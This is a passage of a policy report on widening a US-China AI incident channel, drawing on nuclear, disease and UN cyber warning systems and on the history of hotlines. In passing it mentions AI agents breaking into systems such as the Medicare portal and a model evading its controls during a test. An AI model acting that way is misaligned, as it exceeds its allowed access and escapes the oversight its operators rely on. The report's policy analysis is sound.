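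To use CATALINK, a leader would type a message into a small, simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would then route the message over whatever networks still work, with a permanently active global mesh network as the last resort. In a mesh, each station can relay messages for the others, so a message can travel around a station destroyed in an attack. The mesh would use several radio wavelengths in case an enemy or a nuclear explosion blocks some of them. A text should arrive within minutes.

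Before any two leaders can write to each other, their governments must meet in person and exchange encryption keys, the strings of characters that lock and unlock messages. Nine states would need 36 such exchanges, one for each pair, though many could take place at a single conference. Each government would build its own devices from a published design, using suppliers it trusts, so none would have to rely on a rival's hardware. The sender decides whether a message goes to one leader or several, and nobody else can read it.

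Selective addressing would be useful for an AI channel too. It would ease much of the concern about leaks in a large group, since states could belong to the network without seeing every message.

The rest of the design fits AI incidents less well. CATALINK is meant to carry short texts between leaders before, during or even after a nuclear war, whereas a warning about a faulty agent has to reach technicians, often with a long list of affected files. Most AI incidents would also leave ordinary networks running, so an AI channel could be much cheaper, with the mesh network or something like it as a backup.

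No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted CATALINK. Its government backers, Switzerland and Germany, have no nuclear weapons, and the Institute is still developing the technology and looking for more states to support it. The Institute thinks the system would be useful even if only some nuclear powers joined, but it needs most of them for the global hotline it plans. Their reluctance does not prove that the design is bad, since they may dislike sharing ownership of a network with their enemies, or think that existing lines and ordinary telephones are good enough. An AI channel would avoid the problem of shared ownership if it used normal communications, but governments that see no need for a many-party nuclear hotline may feel the same about one for AI.

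The Institute for Security and Technology has also published a proposal for a smaller group. *The Phone-a-Friend Option* argues for a crisis line between the leaders of the United States, Britain and France. It is part of a 2024 series on when states would want two-party or many-party communication, which the Institute describes in *Improving Nuclear Hotlines* (2024). Three allies should find such a line fairly easy to set up, and in a crisis it could help them avoid sending a rival three different messages. But it would not let any of them reassure Russia or China. An AI channel among allies would have the same weakness. It would spread warnings among them, but the misreadings most likely to start a conflict are between governments that don't trust one another.

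The history of the Washington-Moscow hotline gives some support to wider membership. In 1967, Johnson and Kosygin could not establish what was happening in Syria without information from the Israeli and Syrian governments. But a call among all four governments might not have gone better, because Israel and Syria were at war and had reasons to mislead, while Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to stay out of the fighting. In a crisis, several powers may need to exchange facts while only two of them negotiate.

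### Would a wider channel survive a quarrel?

China has left American calls unanswered when relations were bad, so a channel between only those two governments could fail when an AI incident would be most dangerous. Official AI talks also lapsed once without a quarrel, when the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in them.

The United States and China were already in dispute over AI before the new dialogue met. Xiao writes that during the summer, American politicians accused Chinese companies of copying capabilities from leading US models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao fears a cycle of retaliation that could undermine the dialogue. Triolo, speaking to VOA, was somewhat more hopeful and thought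 an incident channel could remain useful when tension rises.

In a wider channel, other members could pass messages between two governments that have stopped talking. Suppose that any two members are out of contact with probability *q*, and that each pair's relations are independent of the others'. A direct message from Washington to Beijing then gets through with probability 1 − *q*. A third member can relay it only if it is talking to both sides, which has probability (1 − *q*)². With *k* possible go-betweens, the chance that at least one route is open is

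1 − *q*[1 − (1 − *q*)²]^*k*.

If *q* is 0.2, the chance is 80% with no go-between, 93% with one and 99% with three.

These invented figures overstate the benefit of the wider channel because relations between governments are not independent. A quarrel between the United States and China tends to draw in their allies. If every possible go-between took sides and stopped talking to the other camp, the chance would stay at 80% however many members there were. States that try to keep good relations with both powers, such as Singapore, would be more useful as go-betweens than a larger number of close allies. Delivering a message also doesn't guarantee an answer. China's defence minister declined the American request for a call in 2023, and could have declined it just as easily if it had come through Singapore.

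The more dependable benefit is to other states. If China stopped answering the United States on a two-party channel, the channel would go silent. On a wider one, Australia could still hear from the United States, and Brazil from China. A government that walked out to punish the United States would also lose warnings from all the other members, which might make it hesitate.

However, a larger group will have more disputes between members, because some of them will be on bad terms at any time. If the group must agree unanimously on its budget or on which events trigger its use, two members with a border dispute could delay warnings for everyone. A many-party channel is therefore likely to survive such disputes only if its daily work doesn't require votes.

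Wider membership would give less protection against the loss of interest that ended the first AI talks. If the United States had joined a ten-member channel in 2024 and left in 2025, the other nine members could have continued, but without the government best placed to hear about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As a more modest safeguard, Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies and building formal crisis communication on them later. These contacts may attract less political attention than a high-profile dialogue, although a leader who wants to make a point can still order officials to end them.

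### What other governments have said

Australia made the clearest official statement from a third state, a few days before the United States and China announced their channel. According to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called on the two powers to agree on a global AI pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control. He also said that middle-sized countries should have more influence over the world's response to AI. These requests are partly in tension, because the non-proliferation treaty has wide membership but recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires the rest to do without nuclear weapons. A similar AI pact would include Australia, but not as an equal of the leading AI powers.

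At about the same time, Albanese and other leaders, including those of Canada, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission, said in a joint statement that efforts to contain AI's risks were not keeping pace with its development. This is probably the September call in which 22 leaders asked governments to report serious AI incidents to one another. If so, the signatories had asked for a much wider arrangement than the two-party channel that followed.

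The leaders signed their statement before the channel existed, so it does not show whether Australia, Singapore or the European Union welcomes the channel as a first step or resents it as a private arrangement. It also does not show what Britain, India, Japan or Russia think of the channel. Opinion writers in The Jakarta Post and The Tribune have attacked the idea of leaving AI to two powers, but they do not speak for the Indonesian or Indian governments.

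China agreed to a two-party channel although its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. These positions are consistent, because a line between two rivals deals with a danger that the UN could not remove for them, while general rules for AI affect every country. A central role in governance need not include receiving warnings, and the Chinese text on the channel gives the UN no part in it. China's support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would open the channel to others. A Chinese offer to copy a UN office on notifications, or to let one keep the list of contacts, would be better evidence.

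### Distrust and duplication

Excluded governments could respond by setting up a rival system. Competing institutions already exist for AI more generally. Xiao reports that some in Washington see the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Both began before the two governments agreed on an incident channel, so exclusion from the channel cannot have caused them. The American absence from the Shanghai organisation suggests that inviting many states does not prevent duplication if a leading power stays away.

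Duplication seems more likely to come from national reporting laws than from a second hotline. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian government is considering six obligations for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents. If dozens of countries did the same, a company would have to complete dozens of forms, each with its own deadline, during an emergency. Some overlap is useful, because a warning that fails to arrive by one route may arrive by another. But every extra system needs staff to monitor it, which is a heavy burden for a small government, and officials may lose time if two systems contain different accounts of the same incident.

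Distrust is the more serious danger. Suppose an American AI agent gets into Brazil's electricity grid, and Washington tells Beijing first because it fears that China will be blamed. When Brazil finds out, its officials will wonder what else the two powers have discussed without them. They may then disbelieve the next reassurance from either, even if it is true. Australia's reaction to the Medicare breach suggests how Brazil would respond. Albanese played down the effect on privacy, but he called OpenAI's delay and its choice of a public inbox unacceptable. He would probably have objected at least as strongly if he had learned that another government had known since August.

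Membership would reduce this distrust but not end it, because silence on a voluntary channel would still be ambiguous. But Brazil would at least have a named office to ask, and the other members would know if that office didn't reply.

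## How well have worldwide warning systems worked?

Governments already run three worldwide warning systems that resemble a many-party AI channel, one each for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and cyber incidents. Most states have joined each one. Prompt warnings have been harder to get, partly because officials notice events late and partly because a government may hide bad news if it expects to suffer for reporting it and thinks nobody else will find out.

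| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | International Health Regulations, revised 2005 | UN points of contact directory, launched 2024 |
| Members | More than 120 | 196 | 125, by Russia's count |
| What members must report | Accidents that may send a significant release of radioactive material into another state | Four listed diseases, and any event that meets two of four criteria | Nothing |
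| How fast | At once | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | No deadline for incidents; 48 hours to answer a test |
| Who checks | No inspector, but other states can measure radiation | The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask questions but cannot inspect | UN staff test whether contacts answer |

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials found that their own plant was not leaking and asked Moscow what had happened. Soviet television announced the accident that evening. By then other countries had lost more than two days in which they could have kept children indoors and cows off contaminated grass.

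The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification five months later, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986. Its members now include the United States, China and Russia. Governments could agree so quickly partly because the convention requires little of them until there is a nuclear accident.

Under the convention, a member must send a warning when three conditions hold. The accident must involve its own facilities or activities, or those of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold for this third condition, so the member decides whether its neighbours need to know. The convention covers reactors wherever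 they are, including those on ships, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The first message gives the nature, time and exact place of the accident. The government can send it to the affected states directly or through the IAEA, and must tell the IAEA in either case. It then adds details as they become available, such as the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and monitoring results. The IAEA relays the warning and keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available around the clock. Both the government and the IAEA must also warn affected states that never joined the convention. The drafters thus separated the question of who takes on duties from that of who receives warnings, which the debate over an AI channel often treats as one.

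The IAEA has no power under the convention to investigate a suspected accident or punish a government for failing to report one. Members can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of that procedure when it joins.

Few accidents since 1986 have threatened other countries, so the convention has had few real tests. The largest was the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Japan had little chance of hiding an accident that was televised worldwide, yet the IAEA Director General's 2015 report on Fukushima found that communication with Japan's official contact point was difficult at first. Communication improved after the Director General visited Japan and the IAEA stationed liaison officers in Tokyo. Even a government willing to share information can therefore be hard to reach when the officials responsible for answering are also handling the emergency.

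In a much smaller incident in June 2008, coolant leaked inside the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia. Slovenian officials used the wrong form and told Austria that they were holding an exercise. No radiation escaped, but Austria's government was angry. Countries that send AI notices therefore need to mark clearly whether each one is a test.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none admitted to a release that could explain the readings. In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Olivier Masson and colleagues combined more than 1,000 measurements with weather data and concluded that the material most likely came from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia's state nuclear company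 denied it. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that the convention did not require a warning.

In the ruthenium case, foreign scientists learned that something had happened and roughly where, but they could not make anyone explain it. Detection can also fail. After an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed five nuclear specialists in August 2019, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data to the international network for detecting nuclear tests.

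### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require more of their members. Each state must have a national focal point that the WHO can reach at any time, and must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If the assessment shows that an event may be an international emergency, the state has 24 hours to notify the WHO. A government could therefore notify the WHO three days after the first report and still meet both deadlines.

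Officials use a decision chart. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype always requires a notification. For anything else, they ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

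A government must report an event if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. The chart lists some diseases, including cholera and Ebola, for which officials must always ask the questions, but it also covers diseases nobody has identified yet. For example, if a hospital reports six patients with an unknown pneumonia, two of them dying, the event is serious and unexpected, so the government must report it without waiting to learn whether the disease spreads between people.

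The WHO can act on news reports, doctors' messages or information from another country without waiting for a notification, and ask the government concerned to verify them. That government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it will not cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. Governments must also report signs of a dangerous outbreak in another country when they find them in travellers or goods. These rules make it riskier for a government to stay silent about its own outbreak, because it cannot count on being the only source of news about it.

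#### How long warnings take

In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Emily Chan and colleagues measured delays in outbreaks that the WHO had confirmed. The median time from an outbreak's estimated start to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009, and the median time to a public announcement fell from 40 days to 19. The improvement began well before the revised regulations took effect in 2007, so they cannot explain all of it. The spread of the internet probably helped. Most of the remaining delay came before anyone had recognised the outbreak, and a 24-hour reporting deadline does not shorten that period.

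The Ebola epidemic in West Africa followed the same pattern. The first known patient, a small child in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. The virus then spread for about three months before Guinea's government identified it and notified the WHO in March 2014, and for more than another four months before the WHO declared an international emergency in August.

The early record of COVID-19 is more mixed than either China's critics or its defenders usually allow:

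| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority sends hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leak online |
| 31 December | The authority publishes a bulletin, which the WHO's office in China finds; Taiwan emails the WHO to ask about the cases |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for verification |
| 3 January | China replies and reports 44 cases |
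| 11 January | Researchers in Shanghai publish the virus's genome, more than a week after Chinese laboratories had first sequenced it |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

The WHO first learned of the outbreak from a public bulletin, not a notification. China took about two days to answer a request, although the regulations call for a first reply within one. The delays in sharing the genome and reporting spread between people did more harm, because other governments needed those facts to make tests and decide about travel. The deadlines apply most clearly to the first message, so governments have more room to delay later ones. An AI channel could have the same problem if it set a deadline for the first notice but not for updates.

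Slow reporting was only part of the failure. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the record for the WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably already met the criteria for an emergency when the WHO's expert committee first met on 22 January 2020. It also criticised the many governments that received the warning but waited through February to see what would happen.

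Taiwan's email shows a gap in an otherwise nearly universal system. Taiwan does not take part as a state because China claims it as its territory and opposes its membership of the WHO. Taiwanese health officials still noticed the outbreak on the day of the first bulletin. An AI channel that followed UN membership would also leave out Taiwan, even though Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

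#### Why governments stay quiet

A country that reports an outbreak often suffers for it immediately. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries, including the United States and members of the European Union (EU), had banned travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the country that reported first was not necessarily the one where the danger was greatest.

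A simple calculation shows when such a government has reason to stay quiet. Let *C* be what it expects to lose in trade and travel by reporting, *S* the additional loss if it says nothing and others expose it, and *p* the chance of exposure. Reporting costs *C*. Silence costs *p*(*C* + *S*) on average. Reporting is cheaper if

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *S*).

If reporting would cost a government $1 billion, and being exposed after staying silent would cost $1.5 billion, the government does better to report only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If other states compensated it for half the trade loss whenever it reported, reporting would cost $500 million and the threshold would fall to one-third. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the government's interest in getting help and its officials' sense of duty, but it helps explain why governments might report some emergencies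 more readily than others. Radiation makes exposure likely after a large release, whereas a government may hope that a small outbreak in a remote province will end before any foreigner hears of it.

To lower *C*, the regulations call on states not to restrict trade and travel more than the health risk requires. A state that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly interferes with traffic must explain why, but the WHO cannot make the state stop.

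Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency, required each state to name an authority to carry out the regulations, and created a committee of members to help implement them. They did not give the WHO the power to enter a country uninvited or to punish late reports. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, having already given notice that it would leave the WHO. A system that includes almost every state can therefore still lose the cooperation of a leading power, and its members may follow different versions of the rules.

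### The UN cyber directory

Of the three systems, the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory is the closest in subject to an AI channel, since an AI agent that breaks into a computer causes a cyber incident. It also requires far less of states than the other two do. Its founders drew on contact lists that regional organisations already kept. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, usually in the agency that responds to cyberattacks. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the directory.

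*Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a chapter published by the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the idea for the UN's global points-of-contact directory to a 2013 UN expert report. States agreed to create the directory in 2022 and settled its working rules in 2023. It had 92 participating states when it launched on 9 May 2024, and the UN office planned the first ping test for 10 June, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). Membership had reached 116 by February 2025. In July 2026 a Russian delegate put it at 125, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the permanent forum that has taken over the UN's cyber talks. That is about two-thirds of the UN's members.

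In Dominioni's account of the negotiations, some governments worried about cost, sovereignty and overlap with regional lists, and proposals for drills and tests won little support at first. Those proposals did better once their backers presented them as ways to make the directory work. States were more cautious about larger additions, such as sharing information in real time or settling disputes. They kept the directory voluntary and left most of its procedures for later.

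#### Do the contacts answer?

The UN office runs a ping test of the directory every six months, without announcing the exact time. It emails every contact and asks for a reply within 48 hours. If nobody from a country answers, it writes to that country's mission to the UN. Before the directory's launch, UNIDIR (2023), the disarmament research institute, studied existing directories and found that only a few of the offices running them carried out ping tests.

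An official gave detailed results for the test of 10 December 2024, which appear in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025):

| Result | Contacts | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Answered late | 22 | 8% |
| Did not answer | 67 | 24% |
| Not accounted for in the figures | 13 | 5% |

Of the 112 states then taking part, 46 had replies from all their contacts, 46 from some and 20 from none. So 92 states, which is 82% of the participants and just under half of the UN's 193 members, had at least one contact who replied. The official apologised for holding the test so near the Christmas holidays, but a real attacker might choose that time.

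The test is also easy, because a contact only has to confirm receipt of an email within two days. The contact does not have to understand a technical report, wake a minister or get an infected server disconnected. A 48-hour limit would be far too long for the malicious package in the hospital example, which could reach thousands of machines in that time. These results date from December 2024, and performance may have improved since. In July 2026, the Dominican Republic's delegate asked for the UN to share response figures because they would show how seriously each state takes its commitment. She also warned that a contact named on paper may not be able to respond at every hour of the year.

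Besides ping tests, the UN ran a three-hour online exercise in March 2025 in which contacts practised finding one another and exchanging information during a fictional incident. It ran the exercise four times to suit different time zones, but only in English, for logistical and financial reasons. In July 2026, Canada said a second exercise was planned for the autumn, according to the transcript of an earlier meeting in the same United Nations session (2026). NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia has proposed further cyber exercises under the UN to train developing countries.

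#### What happens in real use

The most specific public accounts of real use are complaints. Germany told the July 2026 session that an unnamed state kept sending it identical messages, even after Germany's cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and explained which other authority should handle the request. Russia complained that some states ignored its requests for political reasons, especially states that accuse others of cyberattacks. It also said that some countries had listed people with no authority to cooperate, or technical contacts who were not always available.

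These could be two descriptions of the same exchanges, though nothing in the record confirms it. Either way, they show how a directory can work technically without building trust. A government that believes the sender is behind many attacks may treat a request for data as an attempt to gather intelligence or to create a record of apparent cooperation. Britain told the session that a state might reasonably choose not to use the directory when an attack is clearly part of another government's deliberate campaign. Digital Watch had reported German and French worries about misuse as early as February 2025.

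The lack of agreed procedures makes such quarrels harder to settle. Cuba asked in 2025 for a protocol stating what information contacts should exchange and when. The UN office circulated a sample message form that March, but states had still not agreed on one by the July 2026 session. Russia wanted separate technical data for the technical contacts, and Thailand wanted fields for urgency and confidentiality. Côte d'Ivoire feared that a complicated form would slow people down in an emergency, while Singapore preferred to let states use the directory flexibly and add rules later. Singapore's approach makes joining easier, but until members agree on what counts as a proper request, nobody can say whether Germany's correspondent was misusing the system.

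When a serious attack occurs, governments seem to turn first to people they already know. The Dominican delegate said that direct technical cooperation between states had been decisive during a ransomware attack on essential public services in her region, and that confidence-building measures had made governments readier to give and accept that help. Tonga's delegate similarly said that existing relationships had brought quick help from partners after a 2025 attack on the country's health system. The EU and the Netherlands described the directory as most useful where two states have no other contact. That role is modest, but it would be valuable if an AI incident involved, say, an American developer and a hospital in a country whose cyber officials nobody in Washington had met.

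*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) compares such measures across six organisations and concludes that governments find them easier to write than to carry out. It also finds that specific deliverables, such as naming a contact, are easier to monitor than general promises. That may help explain why the number of states in the directory is well known but the directory's effect on real incidents is not.

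### A burden on small states

Small states have strong reasons to want a worldwide channel, but they also have the most difficulty running their end of it. Kiribati told the July 2026 session that it has no extensive network with other governments, so a predictable channel could determine whether it faces an incident alone. Nauru said that a small state's response to a serious incident starts with working out whom to call. However, neither state had completed its registration in the directory.

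One obstacle, Vanuatu explained, is that the same handful of officials must often run all the channels it takes part in: the UN directory, the round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, direct links between emergency response teams, and regional arrangements. In Nauru, the same people often handle cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy. Vanuatu asked the UN to say clearly which channel serves which purpose and to avoid duplicating what already works. Its delegate said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

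A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk at all times takes more than four staff working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. If each of 125 members sent one message a month to everyone, every desk would receive 124 a month, or about four a day. A large country could hire more people, but in Kiribati, as its delegate pointed out, every message goes to the same small team that defends the country's networks. The Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation to which all these countries belong, therefore asked states to use the directory in proportion to the need and to consider what small administrations can handle.

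A separate AI channel would add to this load. Its founders could limit the extra work by letting a state name the same office for AI and cyber incidents, sending alerts only to countries that need to act, and clearly marking which messages require a reply. A small state could also share a duty desk with its neighbours. Vanuatu noted that Pacific governments already exchange information within hours when a cyclone strikes, and suggested building cyber cooperation on that practice. Training and money would also help, although another course would be of limited use to an official who already does three jobs.

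### What transfers to AI

The health regulations offer the most useful model for deciding what to report. A short list of events that always require a warning saves officials from arguing about them under pressure, and a few questions can catch events that nobody foresaw. The AI criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose have the same structure. The power to ask about unofficial reports, with a one-day limit for a first reply, would be just as valuable. Once OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, Australia could have used such a rule to ask whether American agents had been in its systems.

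The nuclear convention's definition of responsibility suits AI better than the health regulations' does. The health regulations mostly concern events within a state's territory, a test that is hard to apply when an American company's agent runs on a server in Ireland and damages a hospital in Brazil. The nuclear convention also covers the activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. A similar rule for AI would require the United States to report what an American company's agent did abroad, even if nothing had happened on American soil. The rule would help less with copies of open-weight models that other people run.

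The convention's geographical trigger is less suited to AI. Weather forecasters can predict which countries a radioactive cloud will reach and roughly when, but malicious code can reach any country where somebody has installed the affected software, in any order. An AI trigger would have to count possible spread through software and networks as crossing a border, and it would often be safest to send the first alert to every member.

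AI also lacks many of the domestic licensing and reporting rules that support the older warning systems. Governments license nuclear plants, and many require hospitals and laboratories to report dangerous diseases, so officials have regular ways to learn of problems before they must notify other countries. Such rules are new for AI and cover only some places and incidents.

The largest difference is who can see the event. A serious release of radiation leaves traces that other countries can measure, and infected people eventually seek treatment, sometimes after crossing a border. Many AI incidents leave evidence only in the developer's records. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, its victim noticed nothing for almost three months. In the calculation above, *p* may be close to zero for an incident entirely inside a company, such as a model evading its controls during a test.

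Adding members would raise *p* only for incidents that leave traces outside the developer. If a hundred states compared records of strange activity on their networks, they might recognise the same agent in several places, much as European scientists traced the ruthenium. Governments would need other ways to learn about incidents that stay inside a company, such as rules requiring developers to keep their agents' logs, inspectors with the right to read those logs, and legal protection for employees who report incidents their company has not reported.

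## How have two-party arrangements spread to other states?

Two-party arrangements have often spread, mostly because other governments copied them or because many states joined a separate, looser agreement while the original two kept theirs. The original members have seldom let others in. The hotline, naval and missile agreements that Washington and Moscow put into operation between 1963 and 1988 had no accession clauses. The main exception came in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union broke up and three of its successor states joined existing arms control treaties.

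A common defence of a US-China AI channel is that it can expand to other states later. History partly supports this, but other states usually received less than the founders had, and several waited more than ten years.

### Copied hotlines

The first plans for a hotline included more parties than the hotline itself. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of risk reduction agreements, that the disarmament plans of 1961 and 1962 would have linked heads of state directly to the UN Secretary-General as well as to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union left the Secretary-General out when they moved the talks into a private channel to finish them faster.

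France set up its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain did the same in 1967, rather than joining the existing American line. Both had nuclear weapons and were within range of Soviet ones, so they had the same reasons as the United States to want a line. France also withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, and President Charles de Gaulle was reluctant to rely on Washington to speak for him. Soviet leaders could now reach three Western capitals directly, but the new lines did not let any of those capitals know what Moscow was telling the other two.

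All 17 hotlines that Alberque and colleagues list as agreed between 1963 and 2024 are two-party arrangements, although NATO as a whole is one party to its line with Russia. Mishra (2023), in *Nuclear Crisis Communications*, explains that states built lines for particular regions based on their own history and diplomatic ties. Some announced hotlines may not exist. Miller found that the one China and India agreed on in 2010 still appeared to be pending ten years later because they could not settle the details.

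A copied agreement can also leave out part of the original. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of missiles that would leave national territory in the other's direction. France and Britain made similar agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, but these did not require launch notices.

### Copied rules for navies

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 spread further than any other US-Soviet agreement of this kind. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shouldered each other aside and shone lights at each other's bridges. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying dangerously low over an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The Soviet Union agreed to talks in late 1970. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the talks took two rounds, and US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed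 the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Warner later became a senator and, with Sam Nunn, proposed the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

According to Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, ships under the agreement must stay well clear of one another and avoid manoeuvres that would hinder the other side's formations. The two navies also share a set of signals, give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and contact each other directly after an incident. They meet every year to discuss what went wrong. Alberque and colleagues think the agreement has lasted partly because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which shields it somewhat from politics.

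Eleven other NATO members signed their own versions with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Britain signed in 1986, at least seven more between 1988 and 1991, and Turkey in 2004. Japan and South Korea each made an agreement with Russia in the 1990s, and Indonesia and Malaysia made one with each other in 2001.

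The agreement was easy to copy because other navies met Soviet ships in the same waters and could use a text that had already worked. They did not always need to sign anything, because the US Navy publishes its instructions for carrying out the agreement, and allied navies may use the procedures when they meet Russian ships. But 14 years passed between the original and Britain's version, and the rush of new agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to improve relations with the West. A good text was available all that time, so the timing probably depended on politics.

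The agreement did not spread to China. In 2012 the United States proposed safety rules based on it, but Chinese officials objected that such an agreement implied a hostile, Cold War-style relationship. Some Americans also opposed the idea. Pedrozo (2012) argued in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that it would raise the Chinese navy's standing by suggesting it was the equal of the American and former Soviet navies.

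The United States then tried a format with many members. In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of Pacific navies that includes China's, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code uses many of the signals from the 1972 agreement, but it is voluntary and, according to Alberque and colleagues, leaves out encounters between aircraft. China agreed to the code but does not apply it to its coast guard, which is involved in many of the incidents, and has refused to apply it in waters that it claims as its own, where collisions are most likely.

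Later two-party arrangements drew on the many-party code. The United States and China used it in the memoranda they signed on encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, and Japan and China agreed in 2018 to use it to manage incidents between them. These cases are evidence that two rivals don't always have to reach an agreement of their own first. A text that a whole region has adopted can be easier for them to accept, because signing it implies nothing about their dispute.

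### Treaties that new states inherited

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, such weapons remained in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as in Russia. The treaty could hardly work if it covered only those in Russia, so in May 1992 the United States and the four successor states signed a protocol in Lisbon that made all of them parties.

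The new members could also delay START I. Ukraine's parliament attached conditions to its approval, and its government wanted security assurances and help with the cost of disarming. The treaty took effect only in December 1994. By the end of 1996, all three new members had transferred their nuclear warheads to Russia.

To carry the notices the treaty required, the American Center ran communications links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine under separate agreements with each, according to the State Department's account of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. So even when the treaty gained members, the United States set up three more two-party links rather than connect everyone to the line with Moscow.

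These three states took on the treaty's full duties because they had the weapons it was meant to control. A country that came to host some of the most capable AI systems would have a similar claim to join an AI channel, while one that only faced the risk of harm would have less to bargain with.

The expansion did not last. START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, had only two parties, because the other three, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, no longer had nuclear weapons. Some of the links outlived the treaty. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reported in 2023 that Ukraine had updated its agreement and modernised its link with the United States, and that Kazakhstan was negotiating an update. They do not mention a current link with Belarus.

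China and its former Soviet neighbours took a different approach to their border. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan negotiated as a single joint party, with China as the other, so five states took part in a formally two-sided agreement. In 1996 the two sides agreed to limit military exercises near the border and exchange data on their forces every year. In 1997 they agreed to reduce their forces within 100 kilometres of the border and allow four inspections a year. The four states in the joint party had to agree among themselves first, but that was easier because they had all inherited parts of the same border.

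### An old office with new partners

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at first carried messages between two governments, mainly under agreements on nuclear missiles. On the American Center's tenth anniversary, a State Department official said that it had sent and received 15,000 notifications in support of nearly 20 agreements, and that it communicated directly or indirectly with more than 100 countries. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that by 2023 it served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners, though they may define a partner differently than the official did.

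The additions included the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states tell one another about their forces and exercises. Russia's Center also took on several many-party agreements and handles its notices to China under the border agreements.

The other states did not gain access to the US-Russian line. According to the State Department's account, notices under the Vienna Document and a treaty on observation flights travel over a separate network belonging to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The agreements share an office, including its night shifts, translators and written procedures. This made adding partners easy, because Washington did not need Moscow's consent to give its own staff more work, and a new partner could not see or disrupt messages to Russia.

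This kind of reuse works only if the wider agreement already exists, because an office that carries notices cannot oblige other governments to send them. The reuse also extended the Centers' routine work to other states, rather than help in an emergency.

### Missile-launch notices

#### The two-party agreement of 1988

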